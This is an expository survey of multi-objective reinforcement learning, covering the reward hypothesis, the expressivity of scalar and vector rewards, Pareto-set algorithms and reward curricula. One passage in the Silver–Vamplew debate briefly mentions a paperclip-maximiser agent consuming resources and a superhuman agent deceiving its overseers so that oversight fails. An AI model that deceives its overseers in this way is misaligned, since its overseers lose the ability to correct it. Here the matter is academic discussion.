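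The cap was easy to tune. Lowering it from 2,000 to 1,000 on DeepScaleR, with no other settings changed, reduced average length from 2,462 to 1,643 tokens and accuracy from 50.3% to 47.1%. Price step sizes between 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar final results. Liu and colleagues trained only on mathematics and with a single cap, but the same update can learn a separate price for each of several limits.

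## Can one number always replace the vector?

A learner that adjusts its weight on resource use receives a single number as its reward at any moment, but the way that number combines value and resource use keeps changing. Some researchers hold that one fixed reward is enough for any goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives. If he is right, a vector reward is only a convenience, because every sensible way of valuing a task and its resources has an equivalent single reward.

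### The premises

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, but work out which goals it holds for. Their version of the argument has five premises:

1. A goal is a preference between histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. When chance plays a part, it is a preference between lotteries, which give each history a probability.
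2. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time step onwards, the user likes its lottery at least as much.
3. Maximising reward means having the higher expected sum of rewards from some time step onwards. The discount factor may differ from step to step.
4. A reward expresses a goal if the two rank every pair of policies in the same way.
5. The preference satisfies five axioms.

In the axioms, X, Y and Z are any lotteries over histories:

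- Completeness: the user likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. The user may call a frugal attempt and a full attempt equally good, but can't have no view.
- Transitivity: a user who prefers C to B and B to A must prefer C to A.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same chance of Z never changes which is better. A user who prefers B to C must also prefer a coin toss between B and A to a coin toss between C and A.
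- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. At a price of 1, C scores 4, B scores 1 and A scores 0, so taking C with probability 0.25 and A otherwise is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t before both X and Y multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. Spending 4 units beforehand may make the choice between B and C matter less, but it can't reverse the choice.

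The first four are the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. If the user's preferences satisfy them, each history can be assigned a utility u so that the user ranks lotteries by their average utility. The designer could then reward each step by the change in utility it causes. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

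The condition on time removes this dependence. It means that

u(t, then X) − u(t, then Y) = γ(t) · [u(X) − u(Y)].

Let Y be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Then

u(t, then X) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(X),

which is a reward now plus a discounted future, as in the Bellman equation. The reward r(t) depends only on the latest step, and researchers call such a reward Markov. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward of this kind exists exactly when all five axioms hold, and they provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

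A budget satisfies the first four axioms but not the condition on time. For the robot with 7 units of battery, C is initially better than B by 6, but worse by 4 after a first leg that uses 4 units. The factor γ(t) for that leg would have to be −2/3, which is outside the permitted range.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply by adding what the agent has spent to the state. Bowling and colleagues allow this, since the designer who assigns the reward may observe more than the agent does. A budget is therefore a counterexample only if the state cannot be enlarged. But if the state may grow to include the whole history, the condition on time no longer excludes anything, and the hypothesis becomes nearly trivial for every goal that satisfies the other four axioms.

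### Strict priority has no break-even point

Strict priority breaks continuity. Suppose saving resources comes first, so the user prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B, but no mixture is. A fair coin toss between A and C is better than B, because on average it gains more and uses the same amount of resources. If the probability of C is below 0.5, the mixture uses less than B and is also better. If it is above 0.5, the mixture uses more than B and is worse.

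A high price comes close to strict priority. At a price of 2.5, the three courses score 0, −3.5 and −5, which puts them in the same order as strict priority does. But taking C with probability 0.6 scores 6 − 2.5 × 3.6 = −3, so this mixture ranks above B, whereas under strict priority it ranks below. Raising the price shrinks the range of mixtures ranked wrongly but never eliminates it. In practice, the remaining errors may be too small to matter.

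The defender can also reject the preference as irrational. Few users refuse every trade between value and resources, so the continuity axiom describes most people's goals better than strict priority does. Anyone who does refuse needs a different theory. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner developed one in 1953, dropping continuity to extend expected utility to several dimensions.

### A cap on the average reverses preferences

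A cap on average use conflicts with independence. With a cap of 3, the user prefers B to C because C breaks the cap. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent works, with A on tails and either B or C on heads. Choosing C for heads meets the cap and gives an average value of 5, compared with 2 for B, so the user prefers C. Adding the same chance of A to both options has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and show that constraints on averages can also violate continuity.

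Independence also means that the agent never needs to randomise, because if X is at least as good as Y, then X is at least as good as every mixture of the two. But under the cap, tossing a coin between A and C is better than taking either course alone.

A defender may call this user inconsistent. Before the toss, the user wants the agent to take C on heads. After the coin lands on heads, C on its own breaks the cap, so the user switches to B despite learning nothing new about either option. A company with 1,000 tasks a month can answer this charge, because its other tasks actually take place and what they save is available for this one. It therefore has no reason to switch.

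The company's answer gives the defender another argument. If the limit covers a month of tasks, the designer can treat the whole month as one episode and add the running total to the state. The limit is then a budget of 3,000 units, which an ordinary reward can express.

A single number cannot represent a cap on expected use, however much history is added to the state, because a history records only what happened and the expectation also depends on what might have happened. A defender of the single number has to argue that users should care about the resources they actually use. That is plausible for money and energy, but less obvious for a regulator who limits the probability of an accident, since the regulator would have to assign a penalty to accidents instead.

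### Users who have not decided

Completeness fails if a user can't say whether B or C is better. This is different from calling the two equally good, as it is with vectors that have no order. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may be impossible to compare.

An agent has to do something, and whatever it does amounts to a ranking of its options. This is the usual argument for replacing the vector with one number, but the ranking may not be the user's. If the user hasn't settled on a weight and the engineer sets it to 1, the agent will make full attempts, even though the user might, on reflection, have wanted none.

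Averaging over the user's possible preferences is a better reply, but it also loses information the agent may need later. Suppose the user will settle on a price of either 1 or 2, with equal chance. C scores 4 at a price of 1 and −2 at a price of 2, an average of 1, which is higher than the average for A or B. But an agent that can wait for the user's decision would take C at a price of 1 and A, which scores 0, at a price of 2, for an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The average price is enough for choosing now, but the agent needs to know value and cost separately to use the user's decision later.

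### What a scalar reward can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when a multi-objective task, meaning any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on several rewards, has an equivalent scalar reward. A scalar Markov reward is equivalent if it ranks all policies in the same order, with the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor unchanged. The paper proves that such a reward exists only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also gives that ranking.

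They apply the theorem to several rules and list the exceptions:

- Strict priority has no equivalent if at least two of the rewards are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, equivalent rewards rank policies identically, and opposite rewards rank them in reverse.
- Maximising the smallest return has no equivalent unless one reward's return never exceeds any of the others, whatever the policy.
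- Maximising one return once another has reached a threshold has no equivalent unless the two rewards are equivalent, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it.

The example shows how narrow these exceptions are. If A and C were the only courses, task value and thrift would be opposite, because every policy that gained more would also use more. They are no longer opposite once B is available, because the coin toss gains more than B and uses the same amount.

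The theorem assumes that the reward must order all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate note that a scalar Markov reward can always make one chosen policy optimal, as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. For example, a designer who wants B can give a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A and C.

But this reward ranks other policies badly. On the three courses, it equals −v + (5/3)c, a weighted sum that penalises task value and rewards spending. The theorem allows such negative weights. The same formula would give the clumsy attempt, with value 3 and cost 4, a score of about 3.7, even though B dominates it. Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the full ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

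Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a different test. The designer sorts a finite set of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a reward passes if it separates the two groups. A scalar reward does so with a minimum return, and a vector reward with a minimum for each component. Miura considers only policies that do not change over time and represents each by its discounted frequencies of actions in each state. The exact conditions are:

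- A scalar reward can separate the groups if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones.
- A vector reward can separate them if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones. It never needs more components than there are unacceptable policies.

Suppose a coin toss between A and C is acceptable, but always taking A and always taking C are not. No scalar reward can give the coin toss a higher return than both of the other policies, because its return is always halfway between theirs. The vector reward can distinguish the acceptable policy if we require at least 5 for task value and at least −3 for the resource component. Always taking A fails the first requirement, always taking C fails the second, and the coin toss meets both.

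A vector reward can always separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones if all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. Vector rewards with minimums are therefore strictly more expressive than scalar ones. Miura leaves open what happens if the acceptable policies are the Pareto-optimal ones. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra expressive power comes from admitting goals that break at least one axiom, so the result will not persuade anyone who considers such goals irrational.

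### Goals with different discount rates

Combining goals can fail even when each goal satisfies all the axioms. In Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives:

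| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It repeats this every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no general way of combining goals avoids this kind of problem with a Markov reward. He sets four conditions. First, the separate and combined preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Second, they must be dynamically consistent, so that today's preference about tomorrow's actions matches tomorrow's. Third, if two options are equally good for every goal, the combined preference must rank them equally. Fourth, the method must work for any set of individual preferences, and each goal must be able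 to affect the result. No method meets all four conditions if there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

The proof compares discount factors. A goal with weight w₁ and discount factor γ₁ should count for w₁γ₁ tomorrow, as seen from today. But the combined agent has its own discount factor γ, which makes the goal count for w₁γ. These values are equal only if γ = γ₁, and the same argument for another goal gives γ = γ₂. A fixed set of weights therefore can't combine goals with different discount factors.

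With equal discount factors, the obstacle disappears and a weighted sum works. This is a principled argument for a fixed weight on resource use, but only for users who care about average value and average use. The robot with 7 units of battery has two policies with the same average return, but only one of them always stays within the budget. The robot's owner prefers that one, even though the two policies are tied on average value and average use.

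For unequal discount factors, Pitis restores a Markov reward by adding one number per goal to the state, so that each goal's weight shrinks at its own rate. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. However, the agent's initial preferences now govern everything it does later. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade, which gives up some consistency.

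### Is reward enough?

Sutton had argued that a reward can express any goal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, makes the bolder claim that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its various abilities. For example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to recognise utensils, remember where they are and talk to people about future mess. The best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. Earlier Go researchers had set separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames and struggled to combine them, whereas AlphaZero learned to handle them together.

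The same reasoning suggests that an agent can learn to save resources without a separate reward for doing so. A robot rewarded only for collecting pebbles benefits from saving its battery, since it can't collect any once the battery is flat. But saving electricity that someone else pays for doesn't increase its reward unless the designer includes that cost. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they regard multi-objective learning as a special case that a general reward-maximising agent would also solve.

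Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues (2021) reverse this argument in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. They treat the scalar reward as the special case, because it is a vector with one component. They accept that a scalar reward may suffice for learning and imitation, but argue that an agent in the real world usually has several conflicting goals, and that weighted sums miss some of the ways to balance them.

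Their argument about changing goals does not depend on those missing trade-offs. An agent that sees only priced rewards at a price of 1 learns that C is worth 4. If the price rises to 2, it can't work out that C is now worth −2, because it never saw the 10 and the 6 separately. An agent that recorded both can switch to A at once. Vamplew and colleagues add that such an agent can follow one trade-off while learning about others it may need later.

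This is a strong argument for letting the agent observe the components, but it doesn't settle what the agent should maximise. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn from observations other than its reward. Their agent could see a meter of resource use and still maximise one number, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their titles suggest.

The argument about safety starts from the pebble collector, which Silver and colleagues imagine inventing new technologies and founding a corporation to gather more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They want safety and ethics to be separate objectives, so that people can see how the agent trades them off, correct it without redesigning everything, and find out which trade-off caused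 an accident. An agent that is unsure which trade-off people want could hand the decision back to them or shut down.

Separate components make a bad trade-off easier to find and fix, but they don't remove the danger by themselves. An agent can pursue a utility function of several returns as relentlessly as a single reward, and the vector omits any harm that nobody thought to measure. Vamplew and colleagues concede that human oversight may fail against a superhuman agent that deceives its overseers.

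### The argument from evolution

Both sides also argue from animal behaviour. Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel as minimising hunger, while Vamplew and colleagues reply that animals have many drives, which act on different timescales. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) widened the debate by listing the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

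Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use the axioms to pin down where biological goals might escape a scalar reward. They grant that having many drives is not enough, because a fixed function can combine the drives and the state can record which one is urgent. Their case rests on two axioms:

- Completeness fails, they argue, because evolution produces organisms that no single scale can rank. Grass and grasshoppers live in different ways, and neither is better.
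- Independence fails because many drives are limits to respect instead of quantities to maximise. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death within bounds, which is a constraint on an average.

The point about completeness shows that an observer can't rank different species, but the reward hypothesis is about the preferences behind one agent's goal, and a grasshopper never has to choose which species to be. The point about independence is stronger, though it applies only to limits on averages or probabilities. An animal that overheats dies, even if its average temperature was mild. Like a battery's charge, body temperature has a limit that applies at every moment, and a scalar reward can express such a limit if the state includes the animal's condition.

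### Existence, design and learning

Even if a suitable scalar reward exists, a designer may not be able to find it, and an agent may not learn from it easily. People on both sides often treat whether the reward exists, whether a designer can find it, and whether an agent can easily learn from it as one issue.

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the reward when the axioms hold. It asks the user to rank every history that consists of a single step or of the same step taken twice. For each history between the best and the worst, the user then finds the probability at which a mixture of those two is equally good. The answers give the utilities u(t) and u(t, t), and so the discount factor γ(t) = u(t, t)/u(t) − 1. The computation is fast, but no user would answer all the questions. With 1,000 observations and 10 actions, there are 20,000 histories to rank, which takes roughly a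 quarter of a million comparisons, and a language-model agent has far more possible observations.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that specifying several rewards is usually easier than specifying one that captures everything. A proof that a suitable single reward exists may do little to help a designer specify it. For example, the reward of 1 for course B is easy to write down, but only after the designer has compared the courses and chosen B.

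A single reward can also be hard to learn from. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent will learn from its reward in a reasonable time, and they say one can construct environments where learning fails. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how often they give the agent useful feedback. Vamplew and colleagues cite experiments in which splitting one reward into several related ones helped the agent learn. A vector can therefore help in training even when the final goal is a single number.

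In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on averages, because these problems have no equivalent ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. Single-reward methods with a learned weight on each constraint can still help to solve them, so he recommends understanding single-reward problems thoroughly before moving on to harder ones.

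## Learning many trade-offs at once

Most of the methods so far need the trade-off before training starts, as a price, a utility function, a cap or an order of priority. An agent can instead learn many policies first and choose among them later, which helps when users want different things or costs change. For example, if electricity costs more by day than at night, an agent trained for a single price may make the wrong choice in one of the two periods. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan's *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* gives the example of a virtual assistant that should answer in detail when a user wants an accurate weather report, but be as brief as possible when it gives directions to a driver.

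### Which policies to keep

A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every user in some class. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, distinguish two kinds:

- A convex coverage set serves every user who values returns by a weighted sum. In the example, it needs only A and C.
- A Pareto coverage set serves every user who wants more value and less cost, however they combine the two. If the agent can't randomise, this set must also contain B, which is the best choice for a user with a budget of 3.

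If users care only about averages and accept random choice, A and C are enough for all of them, because the agent can meet any cap on average use by mixing the two, without new training. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a general version for agents that run indefinitely in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal for any utility function of the averages that increases whenever one objective improves.

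Users who judge each episode separately may need policies that neither set includes, because a coverage set needs only one policy per return vector. For the robot with 7 units of battery, the set could keep the policy that overspends on half its trips and drop the one that never overspends but has the same average return.

### One training run for each weighting

The simplest way to build a coverage set is an outer loop around ordinary training:

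1. Choose a weighting of the goals.
2. Train a single-reward learner on the weighted sum.
3. Store the finished policy and its return vector.
4. Repeat with other weightings, then discard every dominated policy.

Each stored policy requires a full training run, and many runs find a policy that is already stored. Luo and Pappas simulate a sensor with limited energy that decides when to transmit over an unreliable channel. One of its policies is optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so every run in that range would give the same result.

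An algorithm called optimistic linear support wastes fewer runs because it uses the results so far to choose the next weighting. In the example, it could start by training for value alone, which gives C, and for thrift alone, which gives A. A and C score the same at a price of 5/3, where a missing policy could add the most, so the algorithm trains there next. No policy scores above 0 at that price, which proves that either A or C is optimal at every price, so the search stops after three runs.

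Later runs can also start from earlier ones. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (Zhao, Che and colleagues, 2026) first trains one policy for each goal alone, then moves each policy along the front in small steps. At each step, it trains the policy briefly on every goal except its original one, then for longer on all the goals together, and stores the result. Finally, it trains a new policy in the largest gap in the front and tracks the front from there as well.

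On six simulated robot tasks, this method needed 78% less experience on average than three methods that evolve a population of policies. Part of the reduction came from its newer learning algorithm. When all four methods used the same algorithm, the reduction was 66%, and on one task, with a four-legged robot, this method covered the front less well than the other three.

### Sets of vectors inside one learner

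An inner-loop algorithm learns many policies in a single run. Where ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state, Pareto Q-learning stores a set of return vectors. To update an action's set, the agent

1. pools the vectors of all actions available in the next state;
2. discards the dominated ones;
3. discounts the rest and adds the action's own reward to each.

Suppose a robot can stay at home, for a return of (0, 0), or use 1 unit of the resource to travel to a site where it can take A, B or C. Without discounting, the returns for travelling and then taking A, B or C are (0, −1), (4, −4) and (10, −7). Staying at home dominates (0, −1), so the set at home is {(0, 0), (4, −4), (10, −7)}. The agent has learned all three options without a weight on the resource, including (4, −4), which uses B and which weighted sums miss. Later, the user picks a vector and the agent follows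 the actions that lead to it.

The sets can grow very large, however. If chance decided which of two sites the journey ended at, and each site had three undominated courses, the agent would have to consider 3 × 3 = 9 plans. Further random events would multiply that number. An algorithm can shrink the sets by keeping only vectors that are best for some weighting, but it would then discard B.

### Hypervolume, and a comparison of the two loops

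Researchers usually score a set of policies by its hypervolume, which is the size of the region between a chosen reference point and the set's return vectors. With two goals, the hypervolume is an area. Suppose the reference point is (−1, −7), which is worse than all three courses on both goals. For values between −1 and 0, the region is 7 units high, because A uses nothing. From 0 to 4, B sets the height at 4, and from 4 to 10, C sets it at 1. The total is 1 × 7 + 4 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 29.

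Without B, the height is 1 from 0 to 10, and the total falls to 17, a loss of 41%. With a reference point of (−1, −12), the total is 84 with B and 72 without it, a loss of only 14%. A distant reference point can therefore make missing policies hard to notice.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) gives an example of this, comparing Pareto Q-learning with two outer loops on Deep Sea Treasure. Each outer loop trained on 11 weightings for 400,000 steps each. One used weighted sums, and the other used Chebyshev scalarisation, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the ideal is a value of 10 and a cost of 0, courses A, B and C fall short by (10, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 6). With weights of 1/3 on value and 2/3 on cost, their largest weighted shortfalls are 3.3, 2 and 4, so the rule picks B.

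| Method | Policies found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop, weighted sums | 2 | 777.66 |
| Outer loop, Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The results are averages over ten trials. Weighted sums again found only the two ends of the front but scored 97% of the maximum hypervolume, because the reference point was far away at (0, −50). The methods differed more clearly in sparsity, the average squared gap between neighbouring policies, which was 344 for weighted sums and 10 for Pareto Q-learning. The inner loop also learned faster, settling after about 60,000 steps, while the outer loops took about 150,000.

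Chebyshev scalarisation missed seven policies even though it can select points like B, partly because it is non-linear, so the Bellman equation no longer holds. In a second test, an agent collected three kinds of object in a maze of four rooms. Chebyshev scalarisation did worse than weighted sums here, with a hypervolume of 49 compared with 71. Both outer loops trained on 64 weightings, but neither found more than 14 distinct policies.

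Shah and Jeewa recommend inner-loop methods, but their evidence comes from one small grid. Pareto Q-learning could not run in the four-room maze because there were too many combinations of state and action. Shah and Jeewa also saw the outer-loop methods lose good policies found earlier in training. Saving those policies when they are found, as Zhao and colleagues do, would prevent this.

### One network for every preference

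A single neural network can replace both the separate policies and the growing sets if it takes the user's weights as an extra input. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* had already trained such a network, but much later work builds on the version that Yang and colleagues published in 2019. Their network takes a state, an action and a set of weights, and estimates the return vector of the best policy for those weights. Training works as follows:

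1. Draw weights at random, act on them, and record each step with its vector reward.
2. Replay recorded steps under other weights, so that one experience trains many trade-offs.
3. At the next state, compare the network's estimates for all actions and many different weights, and take the vector that scores best under the weights in use.
4. Move the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted vector.

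The third step lets the network reuse what it learned under one preference for others. Suppose it found C while training at a price of 1, but still chooses to do nothing at a price of 1.5. C's vector scores 10 − 9 = 1 at this price, so the network can switch to C at once. The earlier network used only the estimates for the current weights and would have had to find C again. Yang and colleagues report a twofold average improvement over the earlier network in the video game Super Mario Bros.

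Their network learns a convex coverage set, so its choice still jumps from C to A at a price of 5/3. Kubo and colleagues avoid the jump with a smoothed form of the Chebyshev rule:

u(f, ω) = −τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ)

Here f is the average return vector, I is the ideal point, ω holds the user's weights, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. As τ approaches zero, u approaches the negative of the largest weighted shortfall. With almost no smoothing and weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy in the example takes C with probability 5/11 (about 0.45) and A otherwise, which gives an average value of 4.5 and an average cost of 2.7. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of C rises to 0.53. The user can therefore adjust average use gradually by changing the weights, as with an entropy bonus.

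Kubo and colleagues prove that every set of positive weights has exactly one best return vector, that this vector is Pareto-optimal, and that it changes gradually with the weights. Every Pareto-optimal return is also best for some weights. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states but not neural networks.

In each round, their algorithm calculates how much utility one more unit of each return would add. It then uses these amounts as weights to improve the policy, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. One network chooses actions and another estimates return vectors, and both take the user's preference as an input.

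They compared six methods on eight tasks, ranking them from 1 (best) to 6. Their full method had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, compared with 3.75 for the best rival from other researchers. On expected utility, which averages over many possible users, its lead was small (3.12 to 3.38) and well within the margin of error. For tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, they tested only a simplified version because the full update was hard to keep stable.

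A single network need not grow with the number of trade-offs, but training it for one goal can interfere with another. Zhao and colleagues argue that this interference makes performance uneven across preferences. On a test with six goals, their separate policies reached a hypervolume of 50,200 after 67,200 steps, while Yang and colleagues' method reached 36,600 after 500,000 steps. The network's extra input can also be a budget instead of a set of weights, as a later section describes for language models.

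### Computing the exact front

When the designer knows every transition probability, an algorithm can compute the whole front without sampling any weights. The corners of the set of achievable returns correspond to deterministic policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* proves that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always take different actions in only one state. With 8 states and 7 actions, there are about 5.8 million deterministic policies, but only 8 × 6 = 48 of them differ from a given policy in exactly one state.

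The algorithm uses this property to move from corner to corner:

1. Solve the problem for any one set of positive weights to find a first corner.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state, and discard those that other neighbours dominate.
3. Work out the edges and faces that join the corner to the remaining policies.
4. Keep those on which every point has the highest weighted sum for some positive weights, and add their other corners to the queue.
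5. Repeat from step 2 for each corner in the queue.

In the example, the algorithm starts from C, whose neighbours are A and B. The edge from C to A is best at a price of 5/3, so the algorithm keeps it. No price makes the edge from C to B best, so it discards B. Optimistic linear support solves a new planning problem for each corner, whereas this algorithm solves one at the start and then only evaluates policies, which takes much less computation. The tests were small, with at most eight states and four goals.

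Luo and Pappas extend the result to average cost per step over an endless run, if the system settles into a single recurring group of states under every policy. The agent can reach a point between two neighbouring corners by randomising only in the state where their policies differ. Their sensor is an even simpler case. Under its best policies, it transmits once the time since the last successful update reaches a threshold, so each corner has at most two neighbours to check, one with a higher threshold and one with a lower.

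### How the burden grows with the number of goals

A grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two goals, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and almost 3.3 million for sixteen. A single network avoids separate training runs but must still train across the same space of preferences. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) points out that researchers have tested most methods on only two to four goals.

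One method reduces the number of goals by replacing the original rewards with a few weighted averages of them. A second network is trained to reconstruct the original rewards from the averages, so that the averages preserve as much information as possible. Because every weight must be positive, a policy that dominates another on the original goals also scores higher on every average. A policy that is Pareto-optimal on the averages is therefore Pareto-optimal on the original goals too.

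Park and Sung tested this on a simulated junction with sixteen inbound lanes, where each reward component measured the waiting time in one lane. Reducing the sixteen components to four made the hypervolume of Yang and colleagues' method 38 times as large. When Park and Sung dropped the requirement that the weights be positive, the hypervolume fell to zero.

The factor of 38 exaggerates the practical gain. For a single policy, hypervolume is the product of its margins over the reference point, so with sixteen goals, making each margin only about 25% larger would increase hypervolume by the same factor. Averaging also removes some choices. If one average combines energy and time, a user who cares only about time can't tell the agent to ignore energy.

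### Is it worth learning more than one policy?

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* gives two reasons for computing the whole front. Users struggle to choose weights when goals have different scales, and their preferences change. A designer could reply that most users want a single policy and can state a limit. This addresses the problem of scales, because a user can set a cap of 3 units without knowing what a unit is worth. An algorithm that learns a penalty per unit can then find a suitable policy in one training run, and the learned penalty also shows how much reward a slightly higher cap would add.

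A learned Lagrange multiplier is less informative about large changes to the limit. A user who allows at most 3 units per episode gets B, with a value of 4, and may not realise that 6 units would bring 10. Seeing the front could change the user's mind about the limit. But the user still has to choose a point on the front, and Park and Sung note that researchers have paid far less attention to finding out what users prefer than to learning the policies. Most studies assume that the user will supply exact weights after training, but a user who can do that could often have supplied them before training.

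The extra effort of learning many trade-offs is easiest to justify when one agent serves many users or faces changing prices. It is smallest when there are only two goals, such as task value and a single resource. If only averages matter, mixing a few well-spaced policies may then be enough. If every episode has to stay within a budget, the agent needs a suitable policy for each budget it may face.

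## Why the easier goal is learned first

A reward can rank every policy correctly and still lead a beginner to learn the wrong behaviour. With a penalty of 1 per unit of resources, course C scores 10 − 6 = 4, so a skilled agent should make a full attempt. A beginner often uses the resources and then fails. Completing the task takes practice, but saving resources takes no skill because the agent only has to do less. The agent can therefore learn to save resources long before it learns the task, and may stop practising before it becomes skilled.

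### The inaction trap

Suppose a full attempt always uses 6 units of the resource and succeeds with probability q, and success earns 10. With a penalty of 1 per unit, an attempt scores 10q − 6 on average, while doing nothing scores 0, so an attempt is worthwhile only if q is above 0.6. At q = 0.3, each attempt loses 3 on average, so training makes attempts rarer. The agent then gets less practice, and q stays low. Training ends with an agent that scores 0, although with practice it could have scored 4.

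Course B does not solve the problem. If the frugal attempt also succeeds with probability q, it scores 4q − 3, which is positive only when q is above 0.75.

The agent needs a success rate above 0.6λ before a full attempt is worthwhile, which is 30% when λ is 0.5 and 90% when λ is 1.5. An agent that always succeeds chooses C whenever λ is below 5/3, so a value of λ that suits a fully trained agent can be far too high for one early in training.

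This inaction is a failure of training, unlike the inaction that a price above 5/3 causes. A designer can tell the two apart by starting training from a policy that already succeeds. That agent keeps working at a price of 1 but stops at a price of 2.

One remedy is to penalize resource use only when the attempt succeeds. The average score is then q(10 − 6) = 4q, which is positive for any q above zero, so even a poor beginner gains by trying. With a penalty weight of λ, the score is q(10 − 6λ), which is positive whenever λ is below 5/3. The trap therefore disappears for every λ below 5/3, which is exactly the range in which a skilled agent should work.

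But with this remedy, the agent loses nothing when it fails. If a task is so hard that q never rises above 0.5, a full attempt loses 1 on average under the original reward but earns 2 under the altered one, so the agent keeps trying. An agent that can tell after 2 units that it will fail also has no reason to save the other 4.

A penalty that the learner adjusts to meet a cap is less likely to leave the agent permanently stuck. Once the agent stops working, the penalty falls until attempts become worthwhile again. The agent still has to try C occasionally to discover this.

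### Evidence from robot control

Engineers who train robots often penalise effort, and simulated robots sometimes learn to limit their effort without learning the task. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, took 15 standard control tasks and subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the robot's actions. When they trained on the full reward from the start with the highest penalty, the agent earned most of its reward by keeping its actions small and failed to learn several tasks at all, including making a simulated cheetah run.

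One remedy is a two-stage reward curriculum. The agent first trains on the task reward alone, and the penalty is added once its policy fits its own value estimates well enough. This helped most where the agent could learn the task but the penalty interfered with learning. It made little difference on pole-balancing tasks, because small actions are good for balancing anyway, and none where the agent couldn't learn the task even without a penalty.

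To find out why the curriculum worked, the researchers erased parts of what the agent had acquired in the first stage. Erasing its recorded experience had little effect, but resetting its neural networks substantially lowered performance on the three tasks they examined. The skill the agent gained before the penalty was added seems to have kept it from getting stuck.

The follow-up by Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, raises the penalty's weight gradually after task performance levels off. On four robot-arm tasks, where the penalty covered effort and jerky movement, this curriculum raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% with a weight of 0.25 on the penalty and 0.75 on the task. For a mobile robot, it raised the average success rate over three weights from 52.4% to 65.8%.

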